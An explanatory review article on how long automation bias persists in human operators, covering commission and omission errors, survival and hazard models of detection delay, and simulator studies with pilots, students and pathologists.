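# How long automation bias lasts in human operators

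## What does it mean for automation bias to last?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output, or to assume nothing is wrong when it gives no alert, even when available evidence contradicts it. Researchers have documented it among pilots, doctors and control-room staff. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an early flight-simulator experiment by Mosier and colleagues (1992). One engine was on fire, and an automated checklist wrongly advised the pilots to shut down another. Three in four did so, even though the cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. One in four pilots using a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

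The experiment records a single decision, as most experiments on automation bias do, so it doesn't measure how long the bias lasts. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), both the size and the persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. But "persistence" could mean that a pilot takes minutes to notice a fault, or that a worker keeps habits learned while using a machine after the machine is gone.

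### Errors, trust and reliance

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistakes. A commission error means acting on wrong advice from an automated aid, as did the pilots who shut down a healthy engine. An omission error means failing to act because the automation gave no warning. For instance, an aircraft on autopilot drifts from its planned altitude, no alert sounds, and the pilot doesn't correct it even though the altimeter reading doesn't match the flight plan.

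Complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. If an autopilot fails often enough to need regular checks, a pilot who hardly glances at the instruments is complacent, even on a flight where nothing goes wrong. Unlike automation bias, complacency does not require contrary evidence that the operator could have used. But *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review, treats the two as overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both, and concludes that neither novices nor experts are immune.

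Trust is the operator's attitude towards the automation, which might be expressed as a rating of eight out of ten. Reliance is what the operator does, such as leaving the autopilot on. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, place trust in a sequence that runs from beliefs through attitudes and intentions to behaviour, and any step can fail to lead to the next. For example, an operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on. People may also rely on a system they don't trust much. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom had a low opinion of the reliability of risk-assessment software but preferred to use it because it lowered the professional risk of their decisions. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) adds saving time and reducing workload to the motives for relying on a system, and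 describes the relationship between trust and reliance as non-linear. Measuring how long trust takes to return after a failure therefore doesn't establish how long reliance takes to return.

### Weak and strong bias

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, the operator follows the system without consulting available evidence that contradicts it. In the strong form, the operator has taken in that evidence and follows the system anyway.

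Their example of weak bias is an experiment in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated electronic system. In simple cases, wrong advice from the system raised commission errors by 65.8% and omission errors by 33.3% compared with prescribing without advice. Students made commission errors partly because they did less verification, researchers' term for looking up information that could show the advice was wrong.

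Jovchevski and colleagues take their example of strong bias from pathology. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Jovchevski and colleagues count 67 cases in which an expert adopted an AI estimate that contradicted the expert's own earlier one. The switch improved the answer in 29 cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38. Those 38 cases, out of 560 assisted estimates, give a bias rate of 7%.

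Jovchevski and colleagues argue that overtrust is a mismatch between trust and what the system can actually do, so it does not depend on the user's self-confidence. This is their answer to the objection that an expert who is unsure, and has had good experience with the system, may be right to defer. In their example, a loan officer judges an applicant with irregular income to be creditworthy, without much confidence, but an AI scoring system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data contain too few people with such incomes, but defers because the system is usually right. Low confidence does not excuse this, since the officer had a specific reason to distrust the score.

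The loan officer is a persuasive example of strong bias. The pathology experiment is weaker evidence, because the judgement that the AI "overturned" was two weeks old. An expert who had forgotten that judgement was not knowingly overriding it, and two estimates of the same image will differ somewhat even without an AI.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) provides better evidence of what operators knew. The researchers had 88 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system with a diagnostic aid, and questioned each student directly after the student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis. Eleven students accepted it. Six of them had not opened all the readings they needed, four had opened the readings without taking them in, and one could correctly report that the readings contradicted the diagnosis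 but had followed the aid anyway. Strong bias therefore seems to exist, but it was rare in this experiment.

Weak bias can end as soon as the operator looks at the right gauge, but strong bias continues after that. An operator with strong bias may notice a problem long before acting on it, so an experimenter measuring how long the bias lasts has to decide which of these moments counts as its end.

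### Three durations on one timeline

A hypothetical waterworks operator uses an automated aid that diagnoses faults in the pumps and pipes. She can test each diagnosis by opening gauges on a second screen.

| When | What happens | What it marks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 9:00:00 | A pipe leaks. The aid displays "blocked valve", and she confirms the diagnosis without opening a gauge. | Detection delay begins |
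| 3 March, 9:06:40 | She opens the flow gauge, sees the leak and overrides the aid. | Detection delay ends after 400 seconds; post-failure caution begins |
| 3 March, afternoon | Technicians repair the aid. | |
| 10 March to 26 May | The aid makes one correct diagnosis a week. She tests all 12 against the gauges. | Post-failure caution continues |
| 2 June | She confirms the thirteenth diagnosis without looking. | Post-failure caution ends after 12 events |
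| 1 September | The waterworks removes the aid. She now diagnoses faults herself, but opens fewer gauges than colleagues who never had an aid. | Carry-over begins |
| 1 December | She checks as much as they do. | Carry-over ends after three months |

Detection delay is the time from the start of a failure until the operator notices it or acts on it. The failure on 3 March was a silent failure, meaning that the system did not announce it, and for 400 seconds she could have discovered it only by checking for herself. Experimenters usually measure this delay in seconds, as they did when they tested licensed pilots with a faulty auto-throttle in an Airbus A320 simulator. Outside the laboratory it can be much longer. Lee and See mention the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for at least a day after its navigation system malfunctioned, before it ran aground.

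Post-failure caution is the period of lower trust or closer checking after an operator notices a failure. It is most naturally measured in events, such as correct diagnoses, because each event gives the operator a little more evidence about the aid. Long caution helps safety if the aid is still unreliable and wastes effort if it is not, whereas a long detection delay is never desirable.

Carry-over is an effect of working with automation that remains after a break or after the aid is removed. Researchers can measure it in sessions in a laboratory, though months may be a more sensible unit in a workplace. An operator who returns to the same aid after a holiday may be as biased towards it as before. Once the aid is removed, the operator has no output to follow, so any remaining effect is a habit of not looking or a skill that has faded from lack of practice, rather than automation bias in the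 strict sense. A researcher who finds poor performance after removal has to work out which of these is responsible.

The duration of automation bias can be measured in time or in correct diagnoses, and there is no fixed conversion between the two. In Manzey and colleagues' simulator, a fault occurred about every six minutes, so 12 correct diagnoses would have taken about 72 minutes. At the waterworks, they took 12 weeks. If caution fades because correct diagnoses accumulate, the student in the simulator and the waterworks operator should relax after the same number of diagnoses. If it fades because people forget, the waterworks operator should relax after far fewer. A laboratory run with evenly spaced faults cannot separate these explanations, because the number of diagnoses rises in step with the time elapsed. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that such effects usually develop over months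 and years, that their experiment compressed them into a couple of hours, and that it is hard to say how this changed the strength of the effects.

### Testing whether the bias has come back

Suppose the manager of the waterworks wants to know whether the operator is biased again on 2 June. The manager can't tell from her action that day, because the diagnosis was correct and a careful operator would have confirmed it too. Bias shows in an outcome only when the automation is wrong, so the manager would have to wait for a second failure or plant one. But once the operator learns of that failure, she becomes cautious again, and the state the manager wanted to observe is gone. Each operator can therefore yield only one clean observation, because the first test would affect any repeat a month later.

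Manzey and colleagues avoided this problem by testing different people after different numbers of correct diagnoses. Two groups of 22 students met their first wrong diagnosis at the end of the run, one group after 5 correct diagnoses and the other after 20. Two more groups of 22 followed the same schedules but also met a wrong diagnosis at the very start. The experimenters told all the students to expect five half-hour blocks, so that they couldn't guess when the run would end, and stopped the simulation at the critical decision.

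*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), an earlier account of the same experiment, reports that 9 of 44 students made an error by following the aid the first time it failed, and 2 of 44 did the second time. The experimenters had told all the students beforehand that the aid was imperfect and that they should always cross-check it, so a warning alone was evidently not enough to prevent these errors.

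The comparison relevant to duration is between two groups of students who had met an early failure. None of the 22 who had since seen 5 correct diagnoses made the error, while two of the 22 who had seen 20 did. The bias could have been returning, but the difference could just as well be chance, because two errors falling at random among 44 people in two equal groups would both land in the same group about half the time. Tracing the return properly would take much larger groups and many different numbers of correct diagnoses between the first failure and the second.

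The type of the second failure also matters. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), some of the 24 participants experienced missed alarms during training, while the others were only told that failures might occur. Experiencing missed alarms made participants less complacent about the alarms and reduced their omission errors, but it did not change their complacency about the aid's diagnoses or their commission errors. An operator might therefore notice a missed alarm but still follow a wrong diagnosis later the same day.

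Researchers can measure how much operators check an aid's advice even when the aid doesn't fail. In the spacecraft simulation, each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, so the log recorded how much of the necessary information the student had opened before accepting a diagnosis, right or wrong. This provides a measurement at every event without disturbing the operator. However, checking is an imperfect measure of bias, since the four students who opened everything still took in too little. A decline in checking also doesn't prove complacency unless researchers have established how much checking the aid's reliability calls for.

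Trust ratings are even easier to collect, but they are also easier to misread. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do, and overtrust only when it exceeds that. If the technicians at the waterworks fixed the fault, the operator's trust should recover, and she would be wrong to stay suspicious for years. But she may overestimate how much her own experience proves. If the repair had failed and left the aid wrong in one diagnosis out of 20, she would still have had a 54% chance of seeing 12 correct diagnoses in a row. Whether her renewed trust is justified depends on whether the repair worked, which a trust rating of eight out of ten doesn't show.

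## Can the duration of automation bias be described by a probability distribution?

De Boer, Heems and Hurts (2014), in *The duration of automation bias in a realistic setting*, described the duration of automation bias with a probability distribution and tested their model on airline pilots. Such a distribution gives the chance that an operator's delay in noticing a problem exceeds any particular length, so it covers both typical and extreme delays. A waterworks operator who takes 400 seconds to notice a leak might take 20 seconds on another day, and a colleague might take an hour. An average would hide this spread, including the rare, very long delays that are often the dangerous ones.

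A probability distribution can describe the duration of automation bias, at least for one malfunction in one simulator. It is harder to say which distribution is right, because several curves can be nearly identical for the first two minutes of a failure but differ by a factor of 20 or more in the predicted number of failures that last six minutes.

### The survival function and the hazard

The survival function, written S(t), is the probability that a state still continues at time t. Here the state is an uncaught failure, and t is the number of seconds since the failure began. S(t) starts at 1, because nobody has caught the failure yet, and falls towards 0 as operators notice. One formula with this behaviour is the log-logistic:

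S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/a)^b)

The parameter a is the median delay. When t equals a, the formula gives 1/(1 + 1), so half the failures are still uncaught. The higher the parameter b, the more tightly the delays cluster around the median.

With the invented values a = 40 seconds and b = 2, half the failures are still uncaught at 40 seconds. At 120 seconds, t/a is 3 and S(t) is 1/(1 + 3²), or 10%. At 360 seconds, t/a is 9 and S(t) is 1/(1 + 9²), or 1.2%. Out of 1,000 failures, about 12 would go uncaught for more than six minutes.

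The hazard, written h(t), is the rate at which operators catch failures at time t, counting only the failures that have lasted until then. Mathematically, it is the downward slope of S(t) divided by S(t). A hazard of 2.5% per second means that operators will catch roughly one in 40 of the remaining failures in the next second. For the log-logistic, the formula is:

h(t) = (b/a) × (t/a)^(b−1) / (1 + (t/a)^b)

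With the same invented values, the hazard rises from zero to 2.5% per second at 40 seconds, then falls to 1.5% at 120 seconds and 0.5% at 360 seconds.

When the failure begins, there is an even chance that someone will catch it within 40 seconds. If nobody has caught it after six minutes, the wait for an even chance is about another two and a half minutes. Because the hazard falls, the longer the failure has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. However, the hazard describes a group of cases, so it can fall even if no individual operator becomes less attentive. The quick operators catch their failures early, and the remaining cases belong mostly to slow ones.

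### Four distributions and their hazards

The simplest alternative is the exponential distribution, which has a constant hazard. An operator who has not yet caught the failure has the same chance of catching it in the next second after six minutes as after six seconds. This would fit an operator who checks the instruments at random moments, at a steady average rate, and recognises the fault at the first check. With a median of 40 seconds, the exponential distribution leaves 12.5% of failures uncaught at 120 seconds and 0.2% at 360 seconds. The log-logistic example leaves slightly fewer uncaught at 120 seconds but six times as many at 360 seconds.

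The Weibull distribution, S(t) = exp(−(t/c)^k), lets the hazard rise or fall over time, but not rise and then fall. If k is above 1, the hazard keeps rising, which is plausible when the symptoms of a fault grow. For instance, when an aircraft slowly loses speed, its airspeed reading makes the problem more obvious to the pilots every second. If k is below 1, the hazard keeps falling, and if k is exactly 1, the Weibull becomes the exponential distribution.

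The lognormal distribution can describe how long automation bias lasts. Durations are lognormal when their logarithms follow a normal distribution. This tends to happen when many independent influences each multiply the duration. For example, a distracting radio call might double it and a recent training session might halve it. The lognormal hazard, which is the rate at which bias ends among operators who still have it, starts at zero, rises to a peak and then declines. The log-logistic hazard has much the same shape when its shape parameter b is above 1, but it declines faster far beyond the median, so the log-logistic distribution predicts more very long durations. When b is 1 or less, the log-logistic hazard falls from the start.

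The following table compares the four distributions, all with a median of 40 seconds. The Weibull, lognormal and log-logistic each have a second parameter, so they can also have the same share of uncaught failures at 120 seconds.

| Distribution | Hazard per second at 10 s | at 40 s | at 120 s | at 360 s | Uncaught at 120 s | Uncaught at 360 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 12.5% | 0.2% |
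| Weibull (k = 1.09) | 1.7% | 1.9% | 2.1% | 2.3% | 10% | 0.05% |
| Lognormal (standard deviation of the natural logarithm 0.86) | 1.3% | 2.3% | 1.7% | 0.9% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Log-logistic (b = 2) | 1.2% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 10% | 1.2% |

Out of 10,000 failures, about 5 would last beyond six minutes under the Weibull, 52 under the lognormal and 122 under the log-logistic. This difference would matter a lot to an airline that plans for rare, long failures. But an experiment with 35 pilots would rarely reveal it, because even the log-logistic predicts that fewer than one of them would still be unaware after six minutes.

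### Response times in nuclear control rooms

Nuclear engineers used curves like these decades before anyone applied them to automation bias. If a reactor loses coolant, the crew has a limited time to respond before damage begins, and a risk analyst needs the probability that the crew will not respond in time. A time-reliability correlation gives that probability as a function of the time available. It is the survival function of the crew's response time.

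Dougherty and Fragola (1988), in *Foundations for a time reliability correlation system to quantify human reliability*, built a set of such correlations from simulator data. They wrote the response time as a product:

t = τ_R × τ_U

The first factor, τ_R, is the time crews take to respond successfully, and is modelled as lognormal. It is broken down into a median response time, an adjustment for the dominant type of behaviour the response requires, and an adjustment for other influences. The second factor, τ_U, is a lognormal variable centred on 1 that represents uncertainty about the model itself. The arithmetic is easy because the product of two independent lognormal variables is also lognormal, and the variances of their logarithms add.

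A hypothetical example shows why the second factor matters. Suppose the median response takes 5 minutes and the crew has 20 minutes to respond. If the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of τ_R is 0.7, about two thirds of crews respond between 2.5 and 10 minutes after the accident starts, and 2.4% have still not responded at 20 minutes. If the analyst is also uncertain about the curve, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for the natural logarithm of τ_U, the combined standard deviation is the square root of 0.7² + 0.5², or 0.86. The median is still 5 minutes, but the wider distribution raises the probability of no response by 20 minutes from 2.4% to about 5%.

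Dougherty and Fragola reported that analysts had used the system in eleven probabilistic risk assessments, studies that estimate how likely a plant is to suffer various accidents. The human cognitive reliability model, another method from the nuclear industry, expresses time in multiples of the crew's median response time, so that one curve can serve for many tasks. Its original version used separate Weibull curves for practised skills, following rules and reasoning about an unfamiliar problem. A later version uses the lognormal. Some newer methods also take this approach. For example, the IDHEAS method from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, includes a model of time uncertainties and diagrams of what the crew has to do.

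The analogy with automation bias is imperfect. In the control-room problem, an accident has usually set off alarms, and the crew spends most of the delay working out what is wrong and what to do. In a silent failure, the operator may spend most of the delay not suspecting a problem. A distribution that suits diagnosis may therefore not suit the time before diagnosis begins. The engineers' main contribution is comparing a response-time curve with a deadline, since a median delay of 40 seconds may be harmless at cruising altitude but fatal just above the runway.

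### From the size of a flaw to the time it takes to notice

Another forerunner comes from the inspection of metal. A probability-of-detection curve gives the chance that an inspection will find a flaw of a particular size, such as a 3-millimetre crack in a weld. Engineers often use a curve of this form, where s is the size of the flaw:

P(s) = 1 − 1 / (1 + (s/a)^b)

This is one minus the log-logistic survival function, with flaw size in place of time. The parameter a is the flaw size that inspectors find half the time, and b reflects how sharply detection improves with flaw size.

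Georgiou (2006), in *Probability of Detection (PoD) curves*, a guide for the British workplace safety regulator HSE, warns that many people who apply such curves do not understand them well. Some apply a curve derived from pipes to plates, or quote one result for a whole range of metal thicknesses. Others judge an inspection method by the smallest flaw it has ever found, although the largest flaw that inspectors miss is usually much bigger. Researchers studying automation bias could make the same mistakes. A curve for one cockpit malfunction may not fit another, and the fastest pilot's reaction time is a poor guide to the slowest pilot's.

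Georgiou also found that human reliability usually matters less in inspections than other operational and physical factors. This is a reason to be cautious about the analogy, since a detection curve for metal may mostly describe the instrument and the crack. The same could be partly true of cockpits, where the time a failure goes uncaught depends on how far the needle moves as well as on the person who should be watching it.

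*Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines size and time in one analysis. It reanalyses an experiment in which 60 participants used an automated aid to inspect smartphone screens for scratches. Each participant completed 12 scenarios. A training phase, typically of 60 trials, showed whether the aid was 75% or 90% reliable. Over the next 100 trials, its reliability either stayed the same or was 5 or 10 percentage points lower, without warning. Participants pressed a "Failure" button when they first judged that the aid had got worse.

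Tan and colleagues analysed whether each participant had reported a failure by trials 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, rather than the time of the first report itself. They then estimated the loss of reliability that gave a 50% chance of a report. After 100 trials, this was 2.5 percentage points if the aid had started at 75% reliability and 4.6 points if it had started at 90%. After 20 trials, the estimates were 18.2 and 15.7 points, but these are extrapolations because the largest loss in the experiment was 10 points.

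One can also calculate survival functions from the published coefficients. The table shows the probability that a typical participant has not yet pressed the button.

| Starting reliability and loss | After 20 trials | After 60 trials | After 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75%, no loss | 98% | 86% | 69% |
| 90%, no loss | 99% | 96% | 91% |
| 75%, loss of 5 points | 95% | 60% | 32% |
| 90%, loss of 5 points | 97% | 72% | 45% |
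| 75%, loss of 10 points | 86% | 27% | 9% |
| 90%, loss of 10 points | 86% | 21% | 6% |

These curves are log-logistic because Tan and colleagues assumed that the log-odds of having reported a failure rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of trials. The slope of that line is b in the log-logistic formula. They did not test this form against a lognormal or a Weibull. For a loss of 5 points from 90%, the coefficients imply a median of about 91 trials and a b of about 2.3. The hazard on this curve would start to fall only at about trial 102, but the experiment stopped at trial 100, so it could not have shown whether the hazard falls in that condition.

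In the rows without any loss, a typical participant whose aid was 75% reliable had a 31% chance of falsely reporting a failure within 100 trials, compared with 9% for a 90% reliable aid. Participants with the less reliable aid also detected a 5-point loss sooner. A short detection delay can therefore reflect either sharper monitoring or a lower threshold for reporting a failure, and only trials without a failure can separate the two.

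### Thirty-five pilots and a faulty auto-throttle

An auto-throttle adjusts an aircraft's engine thrust, usually to hold the speed the pilots have selected. If it malfunctions without an alert, the airspeed can drift while the crew assumes that the automation is controlling it. An auto-throttle played a part in the 2009 crash of a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 near Amsterdam. *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (Dekker, 2009) analysed the crash as an automation surprise, in which a crew discovers that the automation is not doing what they expected.

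De Boer and colleagues gave 35 licensed pilots an auto-throttle malfunction in an Airbus A320 simulator. They treated automation bias as a stochastic process, meaning that when the bias ends is partly random and only its probabilities follow a rule. Licensed pilots in an airliner cockpit are a better guide to aviation than students at a computer, but the simulator did not move. Pilots in a real aircraft can sometimes feel a change in thrust, and the lack of that cue may have lengthened the delays.

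The abstract calls the distribution "unimodal log-log", which is not the standard name of any one distribution. "Unimodal" presumably means that the delays have a single most common length, with fewer pilots reacting much earlier or much later. This excludes the exponential, whose most common delay is zero, but not the lognormal. "Log-log" might suggest the log-logistic, but it could also describe a Weibull, because a Weibull survival function S(t) gives a straight line when log(−log S(t)) is plotted against log t.

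The choice between a Weibull and a log-logistic distribution affects how the A320 experiment should be interpreted. If a Weibull has a single peak above zero, its hazard keeps rising, so pilots who have missed the malfunction for three minutes are more likely to notice it in the next second than they were after one minute. Under a log-logistic with a single peak, the hazard eventually falls, and those pilots become less and less likely to notice. The term "unimodal log-log" is too ambiguous to show which of these happened, so it would be wrong to treat the experiment as evidence for the log-logistic, or for a bias that becomes harder to break the longer it lasts.

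The measured duration also depends on when timing starts and stops. Suppose an auto-throttle fails, but the airspeed takes 15 seconds to move visibly away from its target. During those 15 seconds the pilot has no evidence to ignore, so automation bias in the strict sense cannot have begun. An experimenter who starts timing at the malfunction adds those 15 seconds to every measured delay.

If the delays after the visible drift follow the log-logistic with a = 40 seconds and b = 2, starting the clock 15 seconds early raises the median to 55 seconds. It also makes the delays look more tightly clustered in relative terms. A log-logistic that matches the middle half of the longer delays has a b of about 2.8 and puts 0.6% of malfunctions beyond six minutes, while the true share is 1.3%. The experimenter would therefore underestimate the share of these long failures by about half.

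The end point is no easier to identify. The pilot might glance at the airspeed after 30 seconds, remark on it after 45 and take manual control of the thrust after 50. The glance is the least reliable of these signs because a pilot can look directly at the relevant instrument without taking in what it shows, like the students in the spacecraft simulation who opened all the readings and still accepted a wrong diagnosis. De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, list the A320 experiment among several studies that identified this "looking-but-not-seeing" as a precursor of automation surprise. Taking manual control is much easier to record, but a duration measured to that point includes any time when the pilot knows that the speed is wrong and still leaves the auto-throttle on. That time would count as strong automation bias if the pilot were deferring to the system, but not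 if the pilot were deciding how best to intervene.

### Less experienced pilots did better on average but varied more

De Boer and colleagues found that less experienced pilots were on average less sensitive to automation bias than more experienced pilots, but their performance varied more. The experiment measured the bias by its duration, so being less sensitive should mean noticing the malfunction sooner. The abstract gives the direction of these differences but not their size. Two invented log-logistic curves can still show how both differences can occur together and why the combination matters.

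Suppose the less experienced group has a median of 30 seconds and b = 1.5, and the more experienced group has a median of 40 seconds and b = 3.

| Time since the malfunction | Uncaught, less experienced | Uncaught, more experienced |
|---|---|---|
| 15 s | 74% | 95% |
| 30 s | 50% | 70% |
| 40 s | 39% | 50% |
| 53 s | 30% | 30% |
| 120 s | 11% | 3.6% |
| 300 s | 3.1% | 0.2% |

For the first 53 seconds, a smaller share of the less experienced pilots than of the more experienced pilots remain unaware of the malfunction. After that, the less experienced group has the larger unaware share, and at five minutes it is about 13 times as large. The airline should prefer the less experienced group if the malfunction becomes dangerous after 40 seconds, and the more experienced group if the crew has two minutes.

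The phrase "on average" is ambiguous here because it could refer to the median or the mean. The less experienced group has the shorter median delay, 30 seconds compared with 40, but its mean is about 73 seconds, compared with 48 for the experienced group, because a few very slow pilots pull it up. A researcher could therefore conclude, without making an error, that inexperience helps by comparing medians or that it hurts by comparing means. For a log-logistic distribution with b of 1 or less, the mean is infinite, and the average of any sample depends heavily on its slowest members.

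Experience might slow pilots down because they have watched an auto-throttle work properly for thousands of hours and have learned that checking it seldom reveals anything. Many recently trained pilots may be quick because they still follow the scanning routine they learned. Others may be very slow because they have trouble interpreting what they see or have too little attention to spare. This would explain why recently trained pilots have a shorter typical delay but vary more. This explanation is a guess, and an experiment that only compares the two groups' delays cannot confirm it.

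The results of Tan and colleagues offer some support for the part about expectations. Participants who had learned to expect 90% reliability took a median of about 91 trials to report a 5-point drop, compared with about 72 for those who expected 75%. The drop from 90% should have been statistically easier to spot, because it raised the aid's error rate by half, from 10% to 15%, while the drop from 75% raised it by only a fifth, from 25% to 30%. A good record seems to have made people treat the first extra errors as bad luck. For a 10-point drop, however, the medians were similar, at about 38 trials for those who expected 90% and 41 for those who expected 75%. If pilots behave similarly, experience would delay them most when a malfunction is subtle and hardly at all when it is obvious.

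Another possibility is that less experienced pilots intervene more readily whether or not anything is wrong, as the participants with the less reliable aid did. If so, they would catch a real malfunction sooner but also take over more often from a working auto-throttle. To rule this out, researchers would need to count unnecessary interventions on flights without a malfunction.

Another simulator experiment found a similar disadvantage for experienced pilots in a task without an automated aid. In *Leans Illusion in Hexapod Simulator Facilitates Erroneous Responses to Artificial Horizon*, airline pilots had to respond to an artificial horizon, the instrument that shows whether the aircraft is banking. In some trials they experienced the "leans", a false sensation of banking. They took about 2 seconds on average to respond, and the more experienced group was 0.46 seconds slower, contrary to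 the researchers' hypothesis. Part of an experience effect could therefore be unrelated to trust in automation, but half a second would explain very little of a 10-second difference like the one between the invented medians.

### Can the hazard reveal the cause?

De Boer, who led the A320 experiment, later became sceptical of the concept he had measured. With Dekker, he argued that terms such as "automation bias" and "complacency" explain nothing and lead people to blame the operator. The two compared two accounts of automation surprise. In the model from Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, complacency grows as long as the operator meets no contradictory feedback. In the account by Rankin, Woltjer and Field, pilots fit what they observe into their current understanding of the situation until the mismatch becomes too large, then suddenly reinterpret what is happening.

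These accounts suggest different hazards, although neither model includes a formula for one. If complacency keeps growing while a failure goes unnoticed, operators should check less, and the hazard should fall. If the mismatch triggers the discovery, the hazard should rise as long as the airspeed keeps moving away from its target. A hazard that rises and then falls would fit a mixture of the two, in which a growing mismatch alerts most pilots early and complacency keeps the rest from looking. It would also fit a group in which every pilot's hazard rises, but some pilots are much slower to notice the failure than others.

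De Boer and Dekker used a survey of 200 airline pilots, rather than response times, to decide between the accounts. Of the 176 pilots who said how they had discovered their most recent automation surprise, 89% had noticed it themselves, 7% had received a warning from an alerting system and 5% had heard about it from the other pilot. They take this as support for the account by Rankin and colleagues, since it shows that pilots can revise their understanding without an outside prompt.

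The inference is weak. The survey included only surprises that pilots had discovered and remembered, so it excluded failures that nobody noticed. De Boer and Dekker acknowledge that pilots may prefer to remember having solved the problem on their own. The survey also did not measure how long the automation had been misbehaving before the pilot noticed, so it cannot show whether the hazard was rising or falling.

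The objection to the term "automation bias" does not invalidate the survival function. If 10% of pilots have not caught an auto-throttle malfunction after two minutes, that figure is equally useful whether one blames complacency or a confusing display. Calling the delay "automation bias" requires further evidence of what the pilots could see during that time and how they interpreted it.

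## How long do automation failures go unnoticed?

Operators in experiments have taken from about one and a half seconds to more than four minutes to recognise an automation failure, and a few never did. Much of this range comes from differences in what operators could perceive of each failure. MITRE's *Lessons Lost*, a review of research on failure detection, describes early experiments in which people quickly noticed that a control had started to work in reverse, probably because the fault soon produced large errors. A fault can go unnoticed for much longer if its effects stay small or the automation corrects them.

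### Autopilot faults, from obvious to subtle

*Automation in General Aviation* (Beringer and Harris, 1997) reports two studies for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, with 29 pilots in the first and 24 in the second. The pilots flew a simulated Piper Malibu, a light aircraft, in a cockpit that did not move. The experimenters told them the study was about routine autopilot use. Each flight lasted a little over an hour and included four malfunctions, so only the first can have been a complete surprise.

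Three of the malfunctions in the first study came without a warning. The table shows how long pilots took on average to disconnect the autopilot after each one began.

| Malfunction | Speed of the deviation | Pilots who disconnected straight away | Pilots who first overrode the autopilot by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty roll command | 6 degrees per second | 5.9 s | 26.3 s |
| Roll sensor fault | 1 degree per second | 11.7 s | 37.5 s |
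| Pitch sensor fault | 0.2 degrees per second | 17.7 s | 46.2 s |

Slower deviations took longer to catch, but not in proportion. By the time the average pilot disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft would have banked about 35 degrees at a steady 6 degrees per second, but only about 12 at 1 degree per second. Pilots therefore weren't simply waiting for a fixed, visible bank angle. Even an obvious roll takes a few seconds to see, interpret and act on, and a slow one gives the pilot more chances to look at the instruments before the bank becomes large.

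The last column mostly doesn't measure detection, because pilots who pushed against the autopilot had already noticed that something was wrong. Several said afterwards that they preferred to fly through a mild fault while they diagnosed it. For the faulty roll command, the median time to disconnection across all 29 pilots was 8.5 seconds and the longest was 107 seconds. Three pilots never diagnosed the pitch sensor fault and flew the aircraft by hand without disconnecting the autopilot.

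The second study included both more violent and more deceptive faults. When the autopilot rolled the aircraft at 12 to 15 degrees per second, the median pilot first responded after 3.1 seconds and the slowest after 4.9. When the attitude indicator (artificial horizon) slowly drifted to a false reading, the median pilot took 35 seconds to recognise the general problem, and the slowest took 263. The autopilot was following the faulty instrument, so the aircraft banked while the display indicated otherwise. Pilots levelled the wings after 22 seconds on average, helped by a faint horizon between the clouds, before they understood what had caused the bank.

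Certification tests at the time allowed pilots about four seconds for an obvious malfunction, one to detect it and three to respond. The median pilot met this limit for the violent roll but would have far exceeded it for the subtler faults. Beringer and Harris recommended allowing pilots more time in tests of subtle failures.

Pilots who noticed a fault early did not always recover from it. In another malfunction, the trim, which adjusts the aircraft's balance in pitch, ran steadily towards nose-down. The median pilot took the first action after 6 seconds, but 13 of the 24 flights ended with the aircraft flying too fast or about to hit the ground. Pilots had to pull a circuit breaker to fix the fault, and the median time to do so was 16 seconds. A warning tone, which sounded for half the pilots, made no detectable difference. In the first study, two pilots had not heard the tone, possibly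 because of hearing loss.

Very short response times can mislead too. In the second study, the fastest first response to the pitch sensor fault came after 0.3 seconds, when the nose had moved less than a tenth of a degree. That pilot was almost certainly touching the controls for some other reason.

Experiencing a failure may also speed up detection for a while. In the first study, pilots responded more slowly the longer it had been since their last autopilot failure, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.54 for three of the four malfunctions. Some of these pilots returned for the second study nine months later and did no better than the newcomers, so the benefit might fade within months. But the samples were small, and pilots who have recently had a failure may also fly more often or have trained more recently.

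### When the autopilot hides the problem

The evidence is mixed on whether pilots notice problems sooner when they fly by hand, which lets them feel the aircraft respond. *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (Van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues, 2025) describes two opposite results from Ephrath and Young (1981). In a simple tracking task, people who controlled the system noticed a change in its behaviour sooner than people who only watched, but in a simulator of large jets, those who monitored noticed heading and pitch deviations sooner than those who flew. Flying a large jet by hand may take up the attention a pilot needs to spot a fault.

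Van den Eijkel and colleagues tested this with 20 licensed pilots in a moving simulator of a Piper Seneca, a small twin-propeller aircraft. Each pilot faced two gradual problems, an engine failure and a build-up of ice, once while flying by hand and once on autopilot. The experimenters told the pilots that they were evaluating the simulator's realism, and mixed in four other flights to make the problems harder to anticipate. They asked the pilots to talk as if to a co-pilot, and stopped timing when the pilot said that something was wrong.

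For the engine failure, the autopilot made no measurable difference to the median delay, which was 20.5 seconds on autopilot and 21 seconds by hand. But on autopilot, 13 of the 20 pilots first noticed the drop in engine pressure on a gauge, while 13 flying by hand first noticed the aircraft rolling and turning. Those on autopilot lost some of the physical cues but seem to have had more attention left for the instruments.

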